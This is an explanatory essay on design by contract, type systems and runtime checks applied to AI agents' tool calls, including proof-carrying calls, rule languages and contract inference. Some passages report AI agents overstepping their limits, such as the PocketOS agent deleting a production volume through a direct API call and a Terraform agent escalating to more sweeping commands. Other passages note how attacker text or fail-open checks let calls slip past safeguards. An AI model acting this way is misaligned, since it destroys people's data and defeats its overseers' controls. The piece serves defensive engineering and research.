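A program written for one component may end up using a replacement. Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing worked out in 1994 what the replacement must satisfy. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, required that anything a programmer can prove about the original also be true of the replacement. For a single operation, this gives two rules:

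original's precondition ⇒ replacement's precondition

replacement's postcondition ⇒ original's postcondition

So the replacement may not demand more than the original or deliver less. A second courier who takes packages up to 8 kg and delivers in three hours can replace Meyer's, but one who takes only 3 kg would turn away customers whose packages were within the original limit. By the same reasoning, Liskov and Wing would not let 32-bit integers replace 64-bit ones, because some calculations that used to succeed would fail.

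Ordinary type checking misses many differences in behavior. A stack returns the newest item put into it, and a queue returns the oldest. Both can have operations called put and get with identical parameters, so a compiler may accept either in place of the other. According to Liskov and Wing, a compiler could check that the parameters and errors match, but somebody has to prove that the rules on preconditions and postconditions are met. They say this proof is usually easy.

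Railway broke the second rule when it delayed API deletions, because a successful call no longer meant that the volume was gone. A new version that guarantees less needs a new name or a different response, even if it is an improvement.

The rules also protect only what somebody has specified, so Hadoop's encrypted output stream could break HBase without violating Java's specification.

### Four kinds of types

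An ordinary type separates text from numbers. Some languages and libraries have types that can express more of a precondition.

Units of measure distinguish 72 °F from 72 °C. If a routine expects Celsius, the compiler rejects a Fahrenheit value or, in some systems, inserts the conversion. Microsoft's language F# has such types built in. In March 2026, a proposal to add a units library to C++ moved on to the standards committee's main library group, according to Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*

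Refinement types restrict a value to those that meet a condition, such as being within a range. Hoare's division routine could declare its divisor as "an integer y where y > 0". The compiler would then reject a call that divides 7 by 0. It would also reject a call that divides 7 by a number n read from a file, unless the program made the call only if n was greater than 0.

Typestate makes the permitted operations depend on an object's state. A program can read an open file but not a closed one. Closing the file changes its type from "open file" to "closed file", and the compiler rejects any later attempt to read it. The compiler must also ensure that no other part of the program still treats the file as open.

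Session types fix the order of messages between two programs. For the API with a preview and a random code that an engineer described after the PocketOS deletion, the caller's side would be:

send request → receive preview and code → send code, or cancel

A program that tried to send the code before receiving the preview would not compile.

All four kinds work on what the compiler can see, and other programs can change the world outside it, as with Meyer's queue.

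### A deletion call that requires proof

PocketOS's agent deleted a volume by sending little more than its ID. A safer operation would take three pieces of evidence instead:

```
prove_environment(id, "staging")   gives  InStaging(id)  or an error
prove_authority(id, person)        gives  Approved(id)   or an error
prove_backup(id)                   gives  BackedUp(id)   or an error

delete_volume(InStaging(id), Approved(id), BackedUp(id))
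```

Only the three "prove" operations can create these values. The first queries the host for the environments that use the volume, and returns an error if any of them is not staging. The second uses a channel the agent doesn't control to request a named person's approval for deleting this volume. The third finds a copy in a separate account and restores it to a test database, much as Grigorev's nightly job does with his backups.

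| Condition | What a compiler can check | What needs a query at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The call includes an InStaging value for this volume | Whether production uses the volume |
| Authority | The call includes an Approved value for this volume | Whether the person really approved, and still does |
| Separate backup | The call includes a BackedUp value for this volume | Whether the copy exists, is stored separately and can be restored |

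A type system must be fairly advanced to check that all three values refer to the same volume. In languages without such a type system, the program can compare the IDs when it runs.

The evidence can go out of date. Somebody might delete the backup or attach the volume to production a minute after the test. So each value should expire after a few minutes, and the host should repeat the quick queries as part of the deletion.

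A compiler also helps only with programs that it compiles. PocketOS's agent sent its request directly to a web API, so it could have written "Approved" in the request itself. To prevent this, the host would have to issue each proof as a digitally signed code and verify the signature before deleting anything. If the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, its request for the first proof would have returned an error naming production. These checks would not help if the host also kept an older operation that required only an ID.

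### Mars Climate Orbiter: a written unit that nothing enforced

On September 23, 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because a program on Earth reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-seconds, while the navigation software expected newton-seconds. The required unit was in the interface specification for the file that connected the two programs, whereas Jézéquel and Meyer said Ariane's limit was in "an obscure part" of a document.

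NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how the error built up. The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and fired thrusters from time to time to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. The firings happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, partly because sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar array. The navigators aimed for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars, but later estimates put it at 57 km, below the minimum of about 80 km at which it could have survived.

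Engineers did fix other faults in the same file. For the first four months of the flight, its format was wrong and the navigators could not use it. Once they could, in April, they noticed in less than a week that it underestimated the effect of the firings. But the file now looked correct, because a number in pound-seconds has the same format as one in newton-seconds.

The navigators also had trouble measuring the discrepancy because they tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its signal, which shows movement toward or away from Earth, and the firings pushed it mostly sideways. They raised their concerns informally and by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting problems. Engineers found the cause six days after the loss.

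Several people could have checked the unit earlier. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for its staff, reports that neither the programmers nor the testers of the ground software had used the interface specification properly. The investigators found no evidence of an end-to-end test. The spacecraft itself also calculated the effect of each firing in the correct unit and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. Comparing the two sets of figures would probably have revealed the factor of 4.45.

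Units of measure in the ground program could have caught the error if the thruster data had been labeled with its unit from the start and the routine that wrote the file had accepted only newton-seconds. Adding them only to the navigation program would not have helped, because that program would have labeled every bare number from the file as newton-seconds. When two programs exchange data through a file or a network, the data has to include the unit, and the receiving program has to reject any unit other than the one it expects.

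### Rules between parameters in web APIs

An API's schema is meant to be an enforceable specification of this kind, since a program can check a request against it. It typically covers parameters one at a time, but many APIs also have rules about combinations of parameters. Martin-Lopez, Segura and colleagues (2020) drew on their earlier review of 2,557 operations in 40 APIs, including those of YouTube, PayPal and Amazon S3, in *Specification and Automated Analysis of Inter-Parameter Dependencies in Web APIs*. They had found 633 such rules in 248 operations (9.7%), and 34 of the APIs (85%) had at least one.

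| Rule | Share of the 633 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter requires another | 35% | GitHub: content_id requires content_type |
| No more than one of several | 18% | Flickr: single_photo or count, but not both |
| Exactly one of several | 17% | Last.fm: an artist's name or ID |
| Arithmetic or comparison | 17% | Twitter: max_id must be at least as large as since_id |
| All or none | 6% | Yelp: latitude and longitude go together |
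| A combination of the above | 4% | Stripe: a trial's end date requires exactly one of two other parameters |
| At least one of several | 3% | Google Maps Places: query or type |

OpenAPI 3.0, the usual format for describing web APIs at the time, could not express these rules. According to its documentation, developers should explain them in prose and return an error if a request broke them. Users had been asking for something better since January 2015. At best, a tool generated from such a description can give an agent the prose explanation.

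Some violations don't cause an error. On Twitter, a search with max_id smaller than since_id returned no tweets. The share-price tool that Hasan and colleagues tested also returned an empty result when its start and end dates were equal.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues designed a small language for these rules. In it, GitHub's rule is `IF content_id THEN content_type`, and Twitter's is `max_id >= since_id`. Their software can check a request against all of an API's rules before anyone sends it. It can also find mistakes in the rules, such as a parameter that no valid request could include.

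MCP tools have an advantage over the APIs in this study because their schemas can express most of these rules. But JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two arguments, so a share-price tool's schema can't require the start date to come before the end date. Even a schema that covered all seven kinds of rule would only relate values within one request, so it could not have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

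### What contracts cost and who writes them

Most evidence on the use of contracts comes from people who favor them. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java. In 14 of them, an average of at least 35% of public routines had a precondition or postcondition. In three, the share was 15% or less. The share usually stayed fairly stable as a project developed, and contracts changed less often than the code they described. In three projects, the share fell as the software grew. The paper suggests that "specification fatigue" may be partly responsible, but some of the drop came from merging in large amounts of other code.

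These projects are favorable cases. The researchers included only projects that already used contracts, and of 44 Java projects officially using the contract language JML, only six had enough contracts and history to qualify. Meyer co-wrote the study, and several of the projects were tools for testing or verifying software. Estler and colleagues acknowledge that the great majority of software has no formal specification. They also counted clauses without judging whether those clauses covered the most important conditions. The study shows that committed teams can maintain contracts for years, but it did not measure whether those teams had fewer failures.

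Contracts are now coming to C++, a much more widely used language. In March 2026, the C++ standards committee completed C++26, which includes preconditions and postconditions. The vote was 114 to 12, with three abstentions. Sutter, who supports the feature, attributes the opposition mainly to lasting technical concerns about contracts. Earlier that month, Neațu (2026) had suggested in *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?* that the committee reconsider how to release them.

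Simple runtime checks can have very little effect on a program's speed. C++26 also includes a version of the standard library that checks for errors such as accessing an item beyond the end of a list. Apple and Google already use such checks, which slow programs by an average of 0.3%, according to Sutter. At Google, they have led to more than 1,000 bug fixes and reduced crashes from invalid memory access by 30%. Only five Google services opted out completely.

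Those checks mostly compare numbers already in memory. The backup test in the deletion call would have to copy and restore a whole database, which could take minutes or hours. That would be too slow for a script that deletes test volumes all day, but reasonable for a production database that a company may delete once in several years.

### Language models as authors of contracts

Language models could make contracts much easier to write, but they tend to leave out preconditions unless asked for them. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) discusses a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number n. Its programmer assumed that n was greater than 1 and not itself prime. In an earlier project, a model that was asked only for a postcondition wrote that the result must be a prime factor of n. A verification tool then reported a bug for n = 1, an input the function was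 not meant to handle.

When Richter and Wehrheim asked models for preconditions as well, verification tools raised fewer of these false alarms, and the preconditions generally matched what the developers had intended. The models saw a function's name, parameters and description but not its code, so they could infer conditions that someone had written down or that followed from common sense, but had little chance of finding others.

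A verifier can also prove that code meets a contract when the contract itself is poor. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a routine that switches a letter between upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. A model wrote a contract for the routine, and a verifier proved that the code met it. But the precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the routine handles correctly. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a routine that turned "b" into "Q" would also have passed. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found that incomplete postconditions like this one are common. For most of the models it tested, fewer than half of the postconditions that passed the tests were complete.

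In a deletion tool, a precondition that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because somebody will probably notice when a harmless call is blocked. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared contracts written with Claude Opus 4.5 for 110 programs with contracts written by hand, and found three preconditions that were too loose and one postcondition that was too strict. The researchers exposed these errors by adding statements that the verifier should reject. When the verifier accepted one, they sent the resulting error message to the model, which corrected all four contracts. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a person or a model still has to think of the calls that should fail.

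### Conditions that nobody noticed

In Eiffel, leaving out the precondition means the same as writing `require True`, so a reader can't tell whether the author looked for conditions and found none or never looked. Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule holds only if the contract is complete, and no compiler can confirm that it is.

A model that writes a contract from existing code can describe what the code does, including accidental behavior such as Hadoop's sorted file listings. But the code may contain no sign that it relies on something outside it, such as the Therac-20's protective circuits.

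Writing conditions down helps people discover some wrong assumptions. According to the Eiffel tutorial, tests often fail on a condition that a developer added only as a precaution, convinced it could never be false. This is a vendor's experience, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to record even conditions that seem obvious. Recording conditions can't help with one that never occurred to anyone.

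The deletion call above requires proof of environment, authority and backup because earlier incidents had shown that each matters. Suppose a company's sales team has started using the staging database for customer demonstrations without telling the engineers. An agent proves that the volume is in staging, an engineer approves the deletion, and the backup restores correctly. The compiler accepts the call and every query succeeds, but the deletion breaks the next morning's demonstration because the call doesn't require proof that the database is unused.

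## Contracts for agents' tools: learned from evidence and enforced in code

A company whose agents use hundreds of tools would need a contract for each one, and writing them all by hand would take a lot of work. *Contract2Tool*, which infers preconditions from existing records of use, has a language model draft the contracts. A program can then either hide a tool until its preconditions hold, or show the tool and block any call that violates them.

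### Showing the agent one tool at a time

In *Contract2Tool*, a contract lists the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label (low, medium or high) and an optional cost. For example, a calendar's update tool requires an event's ID and produces the fact that the event is updated. Its risk is high because it changes something outside the agent.

The same two researchers had already built a filter that uses such contracts. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, argued that a long menu tempts agents to pick tools that sound relevant but are unnecessary or come too early. Their filter works like this for a request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM:

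1. The filter starts with the facts already known, which are the date, a description of the event and the new time.
2. It searches for the shortest series of tools that leads to the goal, an updated event. A tool can come next only if all the facts it requires are known. Calling it adds the facts it produces.
3. The update tool requires an event ID, and the search tool produces one, so the route is search, then update.
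4. The agent sees only the search tool. After the search, it sees only the update tool.

The tools for creating and deleting events never appear.

Filtering tools by their preconditions alone worked poorly. Babu and Iyer found that four models completed 83% of 102 tasks when they saw all 100 tools, but 65% when they saw only the tools whose required facts were known, about six on average. They completed 99% when they saw only the next tool on the route to the goal. Much of that last result came from the filter, because a model that sees one tool only has to fill in the arguments. The filter also received each goal as a ready-made fact, which a real user would not supply.

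This system can add facts but not remove them. If an agent makes a backup and somebody then deletes it, "backup exists" stays recorded as true for the rest of the task. This is harmless when the fact is an event's ID, but it would make the filter unreliable for deciding when to offer a deletion tool.

### Learning contracts from documentation and logs

To test whether a model could write the contracts, Babu and Iyer gave several models different amounts of evidence about the same 100 synthetic tools. A separate step matched the wording of each draft to a fixed list of facts, changing "event identifier" to event_id, for example, and rejected anything not on the list. The scores below are averages across models.

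| Evidence | Required facts | Produced facts | Risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| The same plus the schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The same plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the share of correct labels. The other two give F1 scores, which are lowered by both missing and wrong facts and reach 1 only for a perfect list. If a tool requires two facts and the draft lists just one, the F1 score is 0.67.

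The score for preconditions jumps once the model sees the schema, probably because the benchmark's preconditions are mostly things like an event's ID, which the schema already lists as a parameter. A perfect score on those doesn't show that a model can find unstated preconditions, such as that nobody needs a folder's contents. The risk labels are more worrying, because the models mislabeled a third of the tools even with full documentation.

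More documentation made the list of produced facts slightly worse. Several models wrote that the calendar search produces a list of events, but the filter needed an event ID to continue. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter showed the right next tool at 84% of steps and no tool at 8%. With logs of what was known before and after each call, it showed the right tool at every step. But most of the logs recorded correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, which probably inflates the result.

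With contracts learned from both documentation and logs, agents completed 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 99.0% with handmade contracts and 77.5% when shown all the tools. The learned contracts also reduced average token use per task from 26,172 with all the tools shown to 2,528, because the model no longer had to process 100 tool definitions at every step. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which failed nearly every task even with handmade contracts. Stronger models may benefit mainly by using fewer tokens, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all the tools visible in Babu and Iyer's earlier study.

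The logs came mainly from successful runs, which show much more about what a tool produces than about what it requires. If a log contains 50 successful calls to delete_folder, and each time the path existed, there was a backup, and it was a weekday, the log doesn't show which of these conditions mattered. Finding out would require a call in which only one of them was false, and a record of any resulting harm. But the log also records a harmful deletion as a success, much as ToolObserver's chess engines always returned a legal move.

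The fixed list of facts is another obstacle. A model might work out that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, but the translation step would reject this discovery as invalid if the list had no entry for a separate backup.

### What programs check around a call to a model

A tool's contract gives no protection unless the agent's program enforces it. Weng and colleagues studied enforcement at the call to the language model, a different point from *Contract2Tool*. Their contracts cover what the program sends to the model and which replies it accepts. The two kinds of contract overlap when the reply is a tool call, because checking the reply is then the program's last chance to stop a bad call before it reaches the tool.

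To find missing checks, which leave no trace in the code, Weng and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents for each of the 496 places where a program called a model:

1. The first agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, leaving out how the program checked it.
2. The second never saw the code. It worked out from the description which constraints the call needed. Each had to prevent a specific failure without rejecting any legitimate reply.
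3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that it enforced.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Human reviewers checked every stage, in full or on a sample, and made 17,428 judgments.

The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. In most of these cases, the program checked the right property, but only for some values or on some paths through the code. Programs checked something both before and after the call in 82% of the places where they made one, but only 5.3% of those places met every expected constraint. Programs often tested whether a reply had the right format and less often whether its content was acceptable.

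The 5.3% mostly follows from the 63%, though it sounds much worse. A typical contract had about four constraints. If each had an independent 37% chance of being met, only about 2% of such contracts would be met in full. Both figures also depend on which constraints the AI agents and reviewers thought each call needed, and other analysts might have listed somewhat different ones.

Weng and colleagues judged that 83% of the gaps posed no security risk, for example because a later check caught the bad value or because the worst outcome was a failed run. They traced the most serious remaining gaps to 60 underlying weaknesses and triggered 38 of them in tests. Some required text from an attacker, but a mistake by the model was enough to trigger others.

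For each of the 38, the researchers then wrote a patch of between 1 and 366 lines that enforced the missing constraint. The patches stopped the original failure in every case, which is good evidence that the missing constraints mattered. In 23 cases the patch closed the gap completely. In the other 15 some risk remained, often because a simple test could not check what the text meant.

In 15 of the 22 cases where a weakness did not trigger, the model had refused to produce the bad value or its provider's safety filter had blocked it. These weaknesses could still trigger with a different model, and a developer can switch models without changing any of the surrounding code.

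### Asked for, checked or made impossible

Weng and colleagues sorted constraints into three levels of assurance, according to whether a program instructs the model to comply, checks the condition in code, or withholds the capability needed to violate it. The table applies these levels to one precondition of delete_folder, that the folder must be inside a project's "build" directory.

| Level | What the developer does | How it can fail |
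|---|---|---|
| Asked for in the prompt | Tells the agent to delete only folders inside "build" | The model forgets, misunderstands or follows other text |
| Checked in code | Has the tool work out the full path and refuse any folder outside "build" | The check has a bug, or the agent deletes the folder by another route |
| Made impossible | Runs the agent in a container that holds only a "build" directory | Somebody sets up the container wrongly |

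Weng and colleagues consider a constraint at the third level unbreakable. That is true if the capability is really absent, but people can be wrong about this. Anthropic thought its test network had no internet connection, and Crane thought PocketOS's token could only manage domains. In both cases the capability was present, so its supposed absence needed to be tested.

Developers seldom build the third level. Weng and colleagues found that only 25% of the constraints that called for it had it, while 40% had a check in code and 8% had an instruction in the prompt. Model calls that could steer a program were generally no better protected than other model calls. Hiding a tool from the menu reaches the third level only if the program also rejects calls to tools it has not offered, and some programs in the study ran such calls.

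The right level also depends on the precondition. A container can enforce the edge of a directory because that edge is fixed. Whether anyone still needs a particular folder varies from one call to the next. Making it impossible to delete a needed folder would mean never letting the agent delete anything, so a condition like this needs a check when the call is made.

### Rules that run before each call

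Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. A rule for delete_folder might be:

```
rule @protect_folder
trigger delete_folder
check   !has_tested_backup
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before every call to delete_folder, the function has_tested_backup checks for a backup. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the function finds no backup, the rule applies and the agent's program asks the user whether to continue. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider.

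The rules added almost no time. For an agent that wrote code, testing a condition took about 3 milliseconds, while an average run took 25 seconds. In tests with an agent controlling a robot, the rules blocked every hazardous action in ten categories, such as fire and breakage. Without them, the agent had carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so the result shows that a check works when somebody has foreseen the danger.

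The rules also caused some false refusals. The robot agent completed 58.62% of safe tasks without the rules and 54.26% with them, a loss of about one in 13 tasks that it would otherwise have finished. The code-writing agent's rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them (17%) harmless. A false alarm that goes to a person does less harm than an outright refusal, unless that person starts approving out of habit.

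Rules written by a model were sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow. Given the guideline not to pour liquids in ways that cause damage, OpenAI's o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another of its rules protected only the configuration files named in the examples and missed similar ones. o1 is now old, but vague instructions will also cause trouble for newer models.

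Even a correct refusal can cause problems if the agent doesn't know what to do next. The Terraform agent responded to difficulties by running a more sweeping command. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the check with a plan. Before the first tool call, a model writes out the whole procedure, and a verification program tests it against the tools' contracts and the company's policies. For example, if an airline's policy requires checking, before a cancellation, that no flight has been flown, a plan without that check fails and the model has to repair it. During the task, a monitor blocks any call that would violate a rule, and the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

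On 207 tasks with four models, agents using this system completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives. Every run conformed to the rules, compared with 93% for the best alternative. Perfect conformance is less impressive than the gain in completed tasks, because the monitor blocks exactly the violations that lower the conformance score. If nobody wrote a rule, the monitor would not block violations of it and the score would not count them. He and colleagues had a model draft the contracts and policies, then went through the policies clause by clause themselves and added what was missing.

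A runtime check also needs a safe default for when the check itself fails. Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps in which a program treated a failed or invalid reply as acceptable. In one coding agent, an optional policy check approved a tool call if the model judging the call failed to answer. A deletion tool should instead block the deletion when its check returns no answer.

These rules can check only the calls that pass through the code enforcing them. According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), most runtime safeguards act at the point where an agent calls a tool. PocketOS's agent called Railway's API directly, so a rule attached to a tool named "delete volume" would never have run. The rule would have had to inspect every command the agent could use to reach the network, or Railway would have had to enforce it.

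### Contracts that go out of date

A correct contract can become wrong when the tool changes. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) ties each contract to a version of the tool and a fingerprint of its approved API description. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the description's contents, so almost any edit produces a different one. Other checks compare details of each call with the contract, such as the tool's name, the caller's permissions and how destructive the call is.

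Gupta tested this on 45 invented calls. The full set of checks caught all 35 faulty calls and accepted all 10 safe ones, while checking the schema alone caught only eight faulty calls. Gupta wrote both the checks and the calls, so this mainly shows that the program works as designed. None of the 45 calls involved a changed fingerprint. A separate test showed that the program compares fingerprints only at startup, so it misses later edits until somebody restarts it.

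A fingerprint also can't detect a change in a service whose description stays the same. For months after Railway began delaying API deletions by 48 hours, its API page still described deletion as permanent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that earlier work on contracts for agents assumes the contract is correct and doesn't audit the software behind it, although either may be wrong.

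Checking the postcondition would help here. After calling volumeDelete, a program could list the project's volumes and see that the supposedly deleted one was still there. The system built by He and colleagues aborts the run if a result violates a tool's postcondition, because they reason that the contract can no longer be trusted. Aborting would have been safer than continuing to try other ways to delete the volume, as Railway's confused users did.

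### State that changes after the check

Even with an accurate contract, a condition may be true when a program checks it and false when the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and rely on it in a later one, when another person or program may have changed it. Agents are prone to this because the model takes time to choose an action after reading the state, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains for agents that use web browsers.

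Checking again immediately before acting shortens the gap between check and action but doesn't close it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that combining three defenses reduced flaws caused by this gap from 12% to 8% of runs in one benchmark.

To close the gap, the service has to check and act in a single step. For example, a host could give a volume's settings a version number and require that number in the deletion request. If the agent read version 17 and somebody then attached the volume to production, the settings would be at version 18 and the host would refuse the deletion. This works only for changes the host can detect, so it wouldn't stop the deletion if a sales team had started relying on the data.

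### A proof with every call

In Meyer's design by contract, the caller is responsible for meeting the precondition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) also requires the caller to prove that it has done so. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only access to the outside world. The agent submits a formal proof with each tool call, and the Airlock runs the call only if a small checking program accepts the proof.

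In their example, a family hires a travel company's agent to arrange a trip. The contract has clauses that must hold at every moment, such as that spending stays within 2,000 euros and that the passport goes only to the consulate. Each tool has a model, a formal description of every state that a call might lead to. The Airlock uses the clauses and the model to work out what the agent must prove:

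In every state that is consistent with what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, the tool's precondition holds, and every state the call might lead to also satisfies the clauses.

The proof must also show that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call the model didn't cover would pass automatically, because any statement about all of its outcomes is true when it has none.

Nobody has to write a separate rule for when each tool may spend money. The agent can book hotels in any order and at any price, provided it proves each time that the total stays within the budget. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the agent's motives. If an email tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to a stranger, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock refuses.

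To deal with changes after the check, the agent proves that the call will stay safe for a certain number of steps. A step is one round of the Airlock's routine maintenance between calls. Suppose the family has 300 euros left, a hotel costs 260, and its price can rise by at most 5 euros per step. A proof for six steps has to cover a price of 290 euros, which is within the budget, but a proof for ten steps would have to cover 310 and would fail. The Airlock doesn't run the call if more steps pass than the proof covers. The method needs a known limit on what can change. If a colleague might attach a volume to production at any moment, the agent cannot prove that the volume will stay in staging unless something prevents the change.

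Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold throughout a task even if the agent is malicious, and a version of the proof has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. They have not yet evaluated the system in practice. An agent may fail to find a proof for a safe call in time, which would be another kind of false refusal. Rejecting every call would also satisfy the safety clauses, so they recommend that any evaluation count completed tasks as well as violations.

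The guarantee also depends on the contract capturing what people want and on each tool's model including everything the tool can do. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. For PocketOS, a contract could have required production data to have a backup at all times. If the model of volumeDelete had included that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, the agent could not have proved the deletion safe. But if whoever wrote the model had missed the line near the end of Railway's page and assumed that backups survived, the agent could have supplied a valid proof and deleted the volume.
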